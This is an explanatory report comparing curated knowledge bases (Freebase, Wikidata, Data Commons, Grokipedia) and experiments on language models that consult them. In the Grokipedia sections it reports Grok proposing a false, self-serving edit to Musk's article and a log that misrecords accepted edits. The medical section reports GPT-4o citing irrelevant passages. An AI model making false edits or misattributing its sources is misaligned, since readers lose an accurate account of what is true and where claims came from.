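| Left after removing names, identifiers, types, descriptions and material with licence problems | 442 million |
| Facts about topics matched to a Wikidata item | 64 million |
| New statements offered to Wikidata's editors | 14 million |
| Editors' decisions to approve or reject by January 2016 | about 90,000 |

Much of the fall at the top of the table comes from Wikidata's more compact format rather than a loss of knowledge. Freebase stored many facts twice. For example, it listed a birthplace under the person and the person under the birthplace. It also needed more than six facts to record that Barack Obama had been president since January 2009, which Wikidata records in one statement. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues estimated that Wikidata's 66 million statements would have come to 110 million in Freebase's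 format.

The largest barrier to moving Freebase's data into Wikidata was matching their entries. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues linked only 4.56 million of Freebase's 48 million topics to Wikidata items, mainly by checking whether both pointed to the same Wikipedia articles. Many of the rest did not meet the criteria Wikidata's editors set for inclusion. For example, Wikidata did not hold Freebase's 11.3 million musical recordings. The unmatched topics averaged 5.7 facts each, compared with 13.9 for the matched ones. Switching from Freebase to Wikidata would have made little difference to a system that answered questions about films or politicians, but one that answered questions about recordings would have lost most of its material.

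References were a separate problem because Wikidata's editors wanted a source for each statement, and Freebase had rarely stored one. Google therefore searched for supporting web pages with Knowledge Vault, a system that extracts facts from the web. The facts it found were usually accurate, but many of the pages were social network profiles, shop reviews or file-sharing sites, which the editors did not accept as reliable, so a true fact could still fail to qualify. Freebase also did not record whether an old date followed the Julian or the Gregorian calendar, so the team discarded exact dates before 1920. That rule covers Marie Curie's birthday, November 7, 1867.

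Freebase required users to credit it and Wikidata puts its data in the public domain, but this licence conflict removed only about 1.4% of the facts.

The editors also distrusted the data's quality. Freebase had classified Boston as a person and given a small French town a country code. They decided against a bulk import, and the team built a tool that showed each candidate statement beside the relevant Wikidata item and let users approve or reject it. More than a hundred people used it, but by January 2016 they had made fewer than one decision for every 150 statements on offer. The team started using a program instead to upload simple facts that people had already reviewed in Freebase, such as birth dates. But only 1.6 million of Freebase's 3 billion facts were of this kind. Freebase was curated in that it had editors and rules, but people had individually reviewed only about one fact in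 2,000.

### Wikidata and its competing claims

Wikidata opened in October 2012. Wikimedia Deutschland develops it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, operates it. Nearly anyone can change an entry, and the change takes effect at once, though other volunteers look for vandalism afterwards. Adding a new kind of relation takes longer because editors must first propose and discuss it. This is partly why Wikidata had about 1,800 relations and other properties in 2015, compared with around 37,700 in Freebase.

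A Wikidata statement records a claim, which may or may not be true. It consists of a property and a value, such as "place of birth: Warsaw", and may also have details such as dates and one or more references. Statements may contradict each other. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues give the example of a disputed border, which Wikidata can describe from each country's viewpoint.

Wikidata editors can rank competing statements as preferred, normal or deprecated. A new statement has normal rank. Editors can mark the best or most current one as preferred, such as the latest population figure, and one known to be wrong as deprecated. Suppose an old encyclopedia gave Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace. An editor could record Kraków with the encyclopedia as its reference, deprecate it, and leave Warsaw at normal rank. The error stays on record so that the next editor who comes across the same encyclopedia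 will know about it. The most common form of query returns preferred statements if there are any and normal ones otherwise, so it would return only Warsaw. But if a program copied both statements into a language model's prompt without their ranks, the prompt would contain two birthplaces and no indication of which was correct.

Wikidata had about 18 million items in September 2015 and, according to Wikipedia's statistics page, 121,853,363 in 2026. The number of editors grew more slowly, from about 6,000 active contributors in mid-2015 (one for every 3,000 items) to about 24,000 a month in 2025 (one for every 5,000). The two counts may define a contributor differently, but the trend fits a worry from the time of the Freebase migration that data would arrive faster than people could maintain it. Audits are needed to measure how often entries are wrong and which people and places Wikidata covers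 poorly.

The item count also overstates how much an ordinary user can learn from Wikidata. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, estimates that about a third of the items have always been metadata, including records of scholarly articles. Bluerasberry, a Wikipedia editor whose university job involves some of the technology the article discusses, writes that Wikidata has been in crisis since 2015 and that its community should have talked about it sooner. The problem has slowed Wikidata's growth for some years. The Signpost's *Technology report* (2026), the column where the article appeared, gives summer 2027 as the target for moving Wikidata to a new query engine, the software that searches the graph.

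On October 1, 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland launched a service that lets AI systems search Wikidata in ordinary language. Until then, a program usually had to write a query in SPARQL, a formal language for searching graphs. The service turns the statements about each item into text and then into a vector, combines vector search with keyword search, and sorts the results by relevance. It also supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools. At launch, the search worked in English, French and Arabic.

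In *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), Wikimedia Deutschland described Wikidata's data as verified and the service as a way to reduce hallucinations, but reported no test. Calling the data verified is generous, because Wikidata accepts statements without references. Readers can check a statement that has a good reference, which is an advantage over a model's memory, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

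Language models still have difficulty finding the right statement in Wikidata. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a talk for the 2026 Wikimania conference, explains that many models can write a grammatically correct query without understanding how Wikidata arranges its data. A model might write a valid query for a person's birthplace, for instance, but use the wrong property. The MCP tools let a model look up items and properties before it writes the query.

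Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, tested how well language models answer questions using tools that search Wikidata. They built 100 questions from a copy of Wikidata made in February 2026, so the copy contained the answers. Half of the questions needed several steps, such as identifying a race from a description of the circuit and the season. With ordinary tool calls, the commercial model gpt-6-luna answered 49 correctly and the downloadable model Qwen3.8-27B answered 60. These calls put all their results into the prompt, and one step in the graph can return thousands. When the researchers let the models store results in a program and read only the parts they needed, the scores rose to 61 and 74. On the questions with several steps, the better model still answered only 28 of 50 correctly. A hundred questions are too few to establish precise rates,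 but a model that fails to find an entry is no better off than if the knowledge base lacked it.

### Data Commons and official statistics

Google started Data Commons in 2018 under R. V. Guha, who had been one of Lenat's main collaborators on Cyc. Its aim, narrower than that of the other three projects, is to make public statistics compatible so that each user doesn't have to. Governments and international bodies publish many statistics, but in separate files with different names for the same places and different definitions of the same quantities. Without Data Commons, someone comparing unemployment with diabetes across US counties might spend most of their time making the files fit together.

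For each dataset in Data Commons, an engineer writes a description that links every column to a shared vocabulary. One column becomes "number of people, female", another "unemployment rate", and every place has a single identifier. Each value keeps its date and source. When two agencies publish different figures for the same quantity, Data Commons stores both but displays one by default, much as Wikidata does with its preferred rank. The curators judge whether a dataset is worth including and what its columns mean. They pass on the agencies' errors and can add their own, for example by treating two definitions of unemployment as the same.

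Data Commons held more than 250 billion data points from hundreds of sources in 2024, according to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who used it in experiments with Google's Gemma models. That number can't be compared with the number of items in Wikidata or rules in Cyc, because a single series, such as the yearly population of every US county since 2000, adds tens of thousands of data points but answers only one type of question.

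Data Commons has its deepest coverage in the United States, where the Census Bureau publishes detailed figures every year for counties, towns and even neighbourhoods. It also has figures for many regions or districts in European countries and India. For many poorer countries, it has little beyond national totals from the World Bank and the United Nations. A question about child poverty in an Ohio county will probably find a recent figure, while the same question about a province of Chad may find only a national estimate that is several years old. Google can't close this gap with better software because it begins with the statistics offices. A model that uses Data Commons may therefore be well informed about one user's home but have to decline or guess about another's.

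Data Commons is still running in 2026. Google engineers do most of the work, and Google has not published the cost. In September 2025 Google released an MCP server that gives models access to the statistics, in the same way that Wikidata's tools give them access to Wikidata. The code is open source, so other organisations can run their own versions, and the United Nations uses one for its development statistics.

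### Coverage, upkeep and ownership compared

| | Contents | Who keeps it up to date | Known cost | Owner and state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | About 30 million rules, mostly common sense | Cycorp's staff | About $200 million | Cycorp; sold to companies, no free version |
| Freebase | 3 billion facts on 48 million topics | Nobody since 2015 | Not published | Google; closed |
| Wikidata | About 122 million items | Volunteers, about 24,000 a month in 2025 | Mostly unpaid work | Wikimedia Foundation runs it; data in the public domain |
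| Data Commons | More than 250 billion data points in 2024 | Google engineers and the agencies that publish the figures | Not published | Google; open to all |

None of the four covers everything a chatbot's users ask about. Cyc has the rule that a person has one birthplace but is a poor source for Marie Curie's, and Data Commons can give the population of Warsaw but not the name of anyone born there. Freebase and Wikidata overlap most and share a geographic slant. When Pellissier Tanon and colleagues plotted the entries of both by longitude and date, most fell on the longitudes of Europe and North America. Both had started from Wikipedia, so consulting Wikidata would have done little to fill the gaps in Freebase.

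Some kinds of entry need more upkeep than others. "Horses have heads" will need no revision, which is why Cyc's rules could survive four decades. An unemployment rate is out of date within a month or a year, and the holder of a political office can change overnight. Freebase's final copy still has the right birthplaces, but it can't show who has taken office since March 2015. A system that used it today would give outdated answers about political leaders, as Lewis and colleagues' system did when they deliberately gave it an old index of Wikipedia.

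These projects have depended on single owners in different ways. Cycorp could withdraw OpenCyc because the full base was private. Google could close Freebase even though the data were open, and the open licence preserved the facts but did not keep people maintaining them. Google now owns Data Commons. If it stopped supporting the project, others could run the code but would have to convert every new dataset themselves. Wikidata looks safer because no company can shut it down, but its vector search was launched on a commercial database from DataStax, an IBM company. The tools switch to keyword search if the vector search is unavailable, so losing it would do less damage.

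The clearest evidence on the cost of curation comes from Google's offer to give Wikidata millions of statements for free. Wikidata's editors would not accept them in bulk, because each statement would have needed checking at the start and monitoring from then on. Cyc's $7 a rule is therefore only part of what an entry costs. Volunteers still have to do the remaining work, though they do it unpaid and only for as long as they want to. A hospital or law firm that plans to connect a model to its own documents faces the same expense, and has to budget for the years after the launch as well as for the launch.

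These histories can't establish which method of curation is best, because the projects also differ in subject, decade, funding and goal. Cyc's disappointments may owe more to Lenat's ambitions for machine learning than to handwritten rules, and Google chose to close Freebase, but not because its facts had proved useless. The four projects are also well known because they grew large. Many smaller knowledge bases disappeared without leaving a history, so upkeep may be harder than these cases suggest.

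These histories show even less about what a knowledge base does for a modern model, because measuring that requires asking the same model the same questions with and without the base. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran such experiments with Data Commons, but no one could have predicted the results from the project's history, because curators don't control how often a model misreads a correct entry or guesses when it finds none.

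## Audits of the contents: errors, gaps, age and slant

Auditors examine a knowledge base without connecting it to a model. They compare its entries with a standard of truth, and their choice of standard determines which defects they can find. A specialist can recognise a wrong date that every encyclopedia repeats, but has time to check only a few articles. A program can compare millions of entries with one another or with a second knowledge base, but it can't detect an error that all the compared entries share.

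Wikipedia and Wikidata are easy to audit because anyone can download their full contents. In October 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes.

### Errors

In 2005 the science journal *Nature* ran the best-known expert comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. It sent specialists pairs of articles on scientific topics, one from each encyclopedia, without telling them which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed the count, objecting that some reviewers had been sent excerpts and had listed as omissions material that was in the full articles, and that *Nature*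 had not checked the reviewers' claims. *Nature* stood by its results.

Wikidata held 1.7 billion statements in November 2025, too many for experts to read. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them by program and found that 72% had at least one reference, which leaves about 470 million with none.

Shen and colleagues also looked for contradictions. They merged statements that expressed the same fact, which left 1.55 billion facts. Their program flagged 2.69% of these for breaking a logical rule, such as giving two different values for something that can have only one, and about 74% of the flags were correct. This suggests genuine conflicts in about 2% of the facts, or some 31 million. That figure isn't an error rate, because some conflicts reflect real disputes, and the check misses a wrong birthplace if no other birthplace is listed.

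Shen and colleagues checked Wikidata against Wikipedia. They searched the Wikipedia pages about each subject, in 316 languages, and found a matching passage for 68% of the facts. The other 32% may still be correct, because the program missed an estimated 24% of the passages it should have found, and Wikipedia leaves out many facts that Wikidata contains. A match is weak confirmation, since volunteers have copied a lot of material from Wikipedia into Wikidata.

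To estimate how often Wikidata is wrong, auditors would have to draw statements at random and check each one against outside evidence. If 3% of the statements were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point. But most of Wikidata's items are obscure, so the overall error rate could differ a lot from the rate for the statements a chatbot's users need.

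### Gaps

Shen and colleagues counted what Wikidata contains. Of the people in their data, 77% were men and 22% women. Of the items with a location, 52% were in Europe and North America, 17% in East Asia and 8% in South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's population lives. These counts alone can't establish the cause of the imbalance. Most past ministers, generals and professors were men, so even a complete record of them would be uneven, but editors may also have passed over notable women. To measure gaps, auditors need a list of what the knowledge base ought to contain.

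Checking an encyclopedia against an outside list shows its gaps more clearly. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) started with 6,846 politicians who had served in national governments between 2016 and 2023. They found articles about only 1,836 of them in both the English Wikipedia and Grokipedia. A hand search for 100 of the missing politicians showed that their program had overlooked only 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the politicians therefore had no article in at least one of the two encyclopedias.

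Another way to find gaps is to compare a knowledge base's coverage with the subjects a language model can write about. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, taking new subjects from the links in earlier articles. Wikipedia covered 567 of a random 1,000 subjects. For 311 of the other 433, they found usable evidence on 133 vetted websites, such as those of governments and academic publishers. That evidence supported 58% of the claims in the model's articles on those subjects and contradicted 0.6%. Many of the subjects missing from Wikipedia are therefore real, and a system that could answer only from Wikipedia would lose the model's information about them.

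The gaps also vary by topic. Wikipedia covered 83% of the subjects that DeepSeek-V3 chose for the US civil rights movement, but 70% of those it chose for the Dutch colonisation of Southeast Asia.

Gaps also vary by language. In Shen and colleagues' data, five languages supplied 63% of the Wikipedia passages that matched a Wikidata fact, while the 200 languages with the fewest matches supplied less than 3%. When a page about the subject existed, the matching program found a match 79% of the time in languages with plenty of digital text and 36% of the time in those with little. Part of this difference arose because the program missed more of the existing passages in smaller languages. A Wikidata statement has the same content in every language, so this gap affects a system that queries Wikidata less than one that retrieves passages in the user's own language.

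### Age

The share of entries that are out of date depends on how often the facts change and how long corrections take:

share out of date ≈ changes per entry per year × average delay in years

The share of entries that are out of date at any time is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the delay in updating, as long as that share is small. If a political post changes hands every four years on average, or 0.25 times a year, and editors take a day to update the entry, about 0.07% of such entries are out of date. If they take six months, the share is 12.5%. For a company that loads Wikipedia into its own search index, the delay also includes the time until it next refreshes the index.

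To measure the delay, auditors need to know when a fact changed and when the entry was updated. Wikipedia and Wikidata keep a public record of every edit, so the date of an update is easy to find. DiResta and Robertson (2026) had to reconstruct it for Grokipedia in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, launched its initial public offering on June 12, 2026. Readers began suggesting the next day that the SpaceX article include this, but it was still missing when DiResta and Robertson investigated for their report, published on August 5.

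They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion dated after late April. Before then, Grok had typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes. To check whether Grok was changing articles without recording it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found that the main text was the same in every pair.

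Grok started processing suggestions for Grokipedia again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). After a five-month freeze, about 10% of entries on offices that change hands every four years would be out of date. During the freeze, readers of the sampled pages submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week, nearly all factual updates. Grok had previously accepted 76.5% of such updates, so it would probably have accepted about 160 a week.

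### Slant

An article can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true, because its writers choose what to include and how to phrase it. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him. But in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) complains that the Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events in his career, plays down bigger ones and contains no criticism of his work.

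*Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, measured political slant in Wikipedia's articles on US politics by counting phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's. Early articles leaned towards the Democrats, and the lean shrank over time. The method treats the midpoint between the two parties' vocabularies as neutral, but that midpoint moves when either party changes its language, and readers in other countries may not consider it neutral.

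David Rozado used a different measure in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He had a language model rate the sentiment of passages that mentioned public figures, and found a mild to moderate tendency to describe those on the right more negatively. This does not necessarily show bias, because a politician convicted of fraud should have a more negative article than one with a clean record. Averaging over many politicians evens out such cases only if misconduct is equally common on both sides, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

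Vlahos and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two articles about the same person. Whatever a minister has done, both encyclopedias are describing the same conduct. Four language models rated 1,394 pairs of articles on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2). All four rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, but they differed widely in how strict they were:

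| Model acting as judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

Claude classified most articles in both encyclopedias as biased, while DeepSeek classified few that way. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more reliable than the estimated share of biased articles in either.

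Vlahos and colleagues also tested whether the ratings depended on politics, using experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia favoured politicians from parties on the economic right, with ratings 0.22 points higher when the party was one standard deviation further right than average. Wikipedia showed no clear lean on economics, but it slightly favoured politicians whose parties supported LGBT equality (0.08 points) or immigration (0.04). These differences are small on a scale from −2 to +2. Both encyclopedias were more often too favourable to politicians than too harsh. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia (2026)*, a separate comparison of 395 article introductions, found that Grokipedia's introductions on US politics were more flattering than Wikipedia's and emphasised conflict less.

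The judges' standard of neutrality is open to dispute. Vlahos and colleagues told them that a neutral article presents significant views in proportion and does not exaggerate fringe ones, a definition based on Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed the definition and repeated 800 ratings, 86% stayed the same, so the definition had little influence. Bias toward a model's own maker is also unlikely to explain the ratings, since even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia. But language models learn from Wikipedia in training, and all four may have picked up its idea of neutrality there. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the models'.

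National viewpoints may matter as much as party politics. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* examined hundreds of articles in several languages and found that topics tied to one country had a larger share of editors from that country. Austrians, for example, are overrepresented among editors of articles about Vienna. They probably know more about the city, but the same pattern applies to wars and disputed territories, where local knowledge and national loyalty are hard to separate.

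Auditors can check where Marie Curie was born against a register of births, but they have no such record for whether a government was a success or how much space its critics deserve. To call a view fringe, an auditor has to decide which historians, newspapers or scientists to count, and people who disagree about the view often disagree about those sources too. Musk complains partly that Wikipedia trusts the wrong newspapers, so an audit that trusts the same newspapers can't resolve that complaint. Auditors can still measure how far an article is from a stated reference point, such as another encyclopedia or the vocabulary of two parties. A result deserves more confidence if several reference points with different origins produce it, but it is still a comparison between sources, not a measure of distance from a neutral truth.

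### How Grok writes and corrects Grokipedia

Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. According to Adair, Musk said that xAI's programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". By August 2026, xAI claimed on Grokipedia's home page that the site had more than 6 million articles. xAI has not published the instructions that Grok follows or explained how it selects sources.

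Readers can mark a passage and suggest a correction, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also makes and rules on its own suggestions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that these made up more than three-quarters of the total by early 2026, based on an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Some of its suggestions were false. One day after the release of a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

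Grokipedia logs the suggestions for each article, but DiResta and Robertson found the log unreliable. A mass rewrite around March 14, 2026, seems to have removed many of the passages readers had attached suggestions to. The software then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. For example, Grok had approved ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The log now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article appears to include the changes.

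This gives one owner more control than Google had over Freebase, which volunteers could edit directly. Grokipedia's readers can't edit articles, and during the freeze they couldn't get a decision on changes they suggested either. Musk's ownership doesn't prove that he dictates what the articles say. CJR reports that his influence over Grok's editorial decisions is unclear, and Vlahos and colleagues could not tell whether the slant they measured came from Grok's training or its instructions.

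### Copied text, new sources and accuracy

At its launch, Grokipedia was largely a modified copy of Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of its articles and found that 56% of them carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but he and Mantzarlis did the study independently.) Articles without the notice could also contain copied text. For example, the opening lines of the article on an Indian power station contained the same mistake as Wikipedia's, "Commissioned on 1996".

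*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited articles in the English Wikipedia. The pairs fell into two distinct groups. In 34% of them, the Grokipedia article closely resembled Wikipedia's. In the rest, Grok had rewritten the article at greater length and in more difficult prose.

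Because Grokipedia copies from Wikipedia, agreement between the two is weak evidence for a claim. Grokipedia's references rarely show the connection. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only about one in 100,000 of its citations led to Wikipedia or a related site.

Grokipedia is less selective about its sources than Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of frequently discussed sources, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations went to sources rated "generally unreliable", compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Sources on Wikipedia's blacklist appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia did not cite it. The difference was larger on controversial topics, where nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's, according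 to figures from Mantzarlis cited in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

Wikipedia has an advantage in this comparison, because its editors wrote the list and discourage one another from citing sources rated poorly on it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the test with website ratings produced outside Wikipedia. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's, so the difference doesn't depend on Wikipedia's judgement.

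Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the politics of the news sites that each article cited, using data on who shares their stories on social media. In the rewritten articles, the sources shifted right on average, though in many articles they shifted left. The largest rightward shifts were in religion, history, and literature and art. Most of the news sources in the rewritten articles still leaned left. Musk had promised to correct Wikipedia's bias, but the changes look more like uneven shifts in some subjects than a consistent correction. The measure covers only news sites, and it rates a site's audience rather than the news story that Grokipedia cited.

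Two studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more than Wikipedia on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most at its launch, compared with two for Wikipedia. In the revised version of *Epistemic Substitution*, which uses data from September 2026, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications from think tanks and non-profit groups. They classified each of nearly 600,000 citations by the work cited, so a journal article counted as academic even if the link led to a general website. They also studied only 1,000 heavily edited topics, and Grokipedia had changed a great deal since its launch. Their result is the better guide to how Grokipedia treats prominent topics now.

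Saeed and Razniewski checked Grokipedia's claims rather than its sources. For the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles with a Grokipedia counterpart, they had a language model extract up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article and compare them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and did not settle the other 19.1%. GPT-5-mini's articles on the same subjects, written from memory, did better, with 86.0% of claims supported and 0.8% contradicted. But they were less than a third as long, so they may have contained fewer of the minor details that Wikipedia leaves out.

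A check against Wikipedia would pass "Commissioned on 1996", because both articles contain it, and would count a true correction of a Wikipedia error as false. Saeed and Razniewski repeated the check with other vetted websites and found that these sites contradicted 1.7% of Grokipedia's claims, so the low rate doesn't depend on Wikipedia alone. The model that did the checking may also have overcounted contradictions. In a sample of 99 of its verdicts from the Wikipedia comparison, it had found 33 contradictions, but a person found only 24.

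Adair's test was tiny but used a better standard, since he knows the facts of his own life. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them outright. A second article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. DiResta found that Grokipedia's original article about her repeated a false claim that her research team had censored 22 million tweets. These are two people's experiences, and journalists are more likely to write about bad articles than good ones. But they show that an encyclopedia can have a low rate of contradicted claims and still contain serious mistakes about individuals, particularly in details that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

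Adair also praised Grok for finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and he thinks its articles sometimes add balance that Wikipedia's lack. The competition may also have benefited Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart received more human edits after Grokipedia launched.

### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

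Other companies' chatbots use Grokipedia as a source, but much less than Wikipedia. In March 2026, Law counted citations in a large collection of AI answers gathered by his employer, the marketing software company Ahrefs (*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, 2026). Grokipedia had about 356,000 citations and Wikipedia had about 24.9 million, about 70 times as many. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less.

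These citations give Grokipedia more influence than its readership suggests, since Law estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many page views as they sent Grokipedia. That influence may already have been shrinking when Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* reported in spring 2026 that Grokipedia had become less visible in Google's results, and then in Google's AI answers and ChatGPT.

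Law's count doesn't show how many answers were wrong, because a chatbot can cite Grokipedia for a correct fact, and many Grokipedia articles closely follow Wikipedia's. The count also predates the freeze. From late April to late September, any chatbot that cited Grokipedia on a current subject, such as SpaceX's finances, was relying on an article that nobody was updating.

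## Experiments on accuracy with and without a knowledge base

To measure what a knowledge base adds, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without it and compare the answers. Many of them use the knowledge base itself as the answer key. An answer copied from a wrong entry is then marked correct, so these tests can't detect when a model repeats the curators' mistakes.

### Statistics from Data Commons

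In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, the Gemma models that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had trained to consult Data Commons. Newer models have long outperformed them, but the experiment is still useful because the team recorded separately whether the model's number and the database's number were right.

The team wrote 101 test questions by hand. Ninety-six were about public statistics, such as which US states have the highest cancer rates. The other five, including a request for a haiku, checked that the training had not damaged the models' other abilities.

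One method, retrieval-interleaved generation, lets Gemma answer from memory and then prints the Data Commons figure beside each number. To teach Gemma to write the necessary lookup questions, the team had a more capable model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, insert them into about 400 sample answers, and corrected the results by hand. Evaluators who knew their way around official statistics websites then checked both numbers in each pair:

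| | Smaller model (366 pairs) | Larger model (114 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

These rows leave about 7% of the pairs unclassified, which matches the share for which Gemma had written an irrelevant lookup question.

A reader who always believed Data Commons would do much better than one who believed Gemma. With the smaller model, only the database was right for about 203 numbers, and only the model was right for 10. But the smaller model got only 18 numbers right, so more than half of its correct numbers appeared next to a wrong official figure, as did 8 of the larger model's 19. Readers would probably trust the official figure in these cases and believe the wrong number.

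In 21% to 27% of the pairs, the lookup software returned a figure that was related to the question but didn't answer it, often because Data Commons lacked the right one. The figure could be a correct statistic about something else, and mistakes by census bureaus explain little of these mismatches.

Many of Gemma's numbers also went unchecked. The paper reports Data Commons returned a figure for only 23% to 24% of the lookup questions, although the paper's own counts imply 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Lookups failed most often because a dataset was missing.

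The other method puts whole tables into the prompt. A Gemma model breaks the user's question into simple queries, the same lookup software fetches the tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried two sizes of Gemma for the first step. About 99% of the numbers Gemini cited were accurate, compared with 39% when it had no tables.

The 99% measures how often the numbers in Gemini's answers matched the retrieved table, so a number copied from the wrong table counted as accurate. Since the same software had found the right figure only 58% of the time in the other experiment, the true accuracy may be well below 99%. It could still be higher than 58%, because Gemini could read a table's headings and ignore a table that didn't fit. The 39% is also uncertain, because it is based on just 28 numbers. Gemini had no tables in that test, so the evaluators must have judged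 those numbers by some other standard.

Nearly all the numbers behind Gemini's inferences matched the tables, but about a quarter of the inferences were flawed. With one query writer, 6% were wrong and 22% went beyond the data. With the other, 20% were wrong and 4% went beyond the data. In one wrong inference, Gemini left a country out of a top five. In one that went beyond the data, it took a median age of 35 to mean that a place had many young professionals and families.

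Only 24 or 29 of the 101 answers used the tables. In most of the other cases, Gemma had written poor queries or Data Commons had no relevant dataset. When an answer did use the tables, outside raters nearly always preferred it to the plain model's. They also preferred answers with a Data Commons figure beside each number, 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. The team suspected that raters just liked answers with statistics. If so, user satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, since about two in five of the Data Commons figures were wrong or irrelevant.

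### Medical questions

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave 200 questions to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval. Half of the questions came from patients, and half resembled the long case descriptions in the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the system fetched 16 passages from a collection of research abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen experts with medical training made 80,502 judgements about the passages and answers. They could mark a claim false even if it came from the collection.

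The system lost useful information at each step. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the 16 passages supported a third of the facts a complete answer needed. GPT-4o then cited only about half of the relevant passages it received. It cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per answer.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% (136 answers) to 62% (124 answers). Llama's fell by one percentage point. For both models, the share of correct individual statements fell by less than two points. The differences are small, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. But accuracy fell on every measure, and so did the share of necessary facts that the answers included.

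When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one, so its high accuracy is not strong support for retrieval. GPT-4o could evidently have produced most of these facts without the passages, and it cited whatever passage was available. Such a citation misleads the reader about where the answer came from. Llama depended more on the passages, with 93.8% of its statements correct when it cited relevant ones and 85.5% when it cited irrelevant ones.

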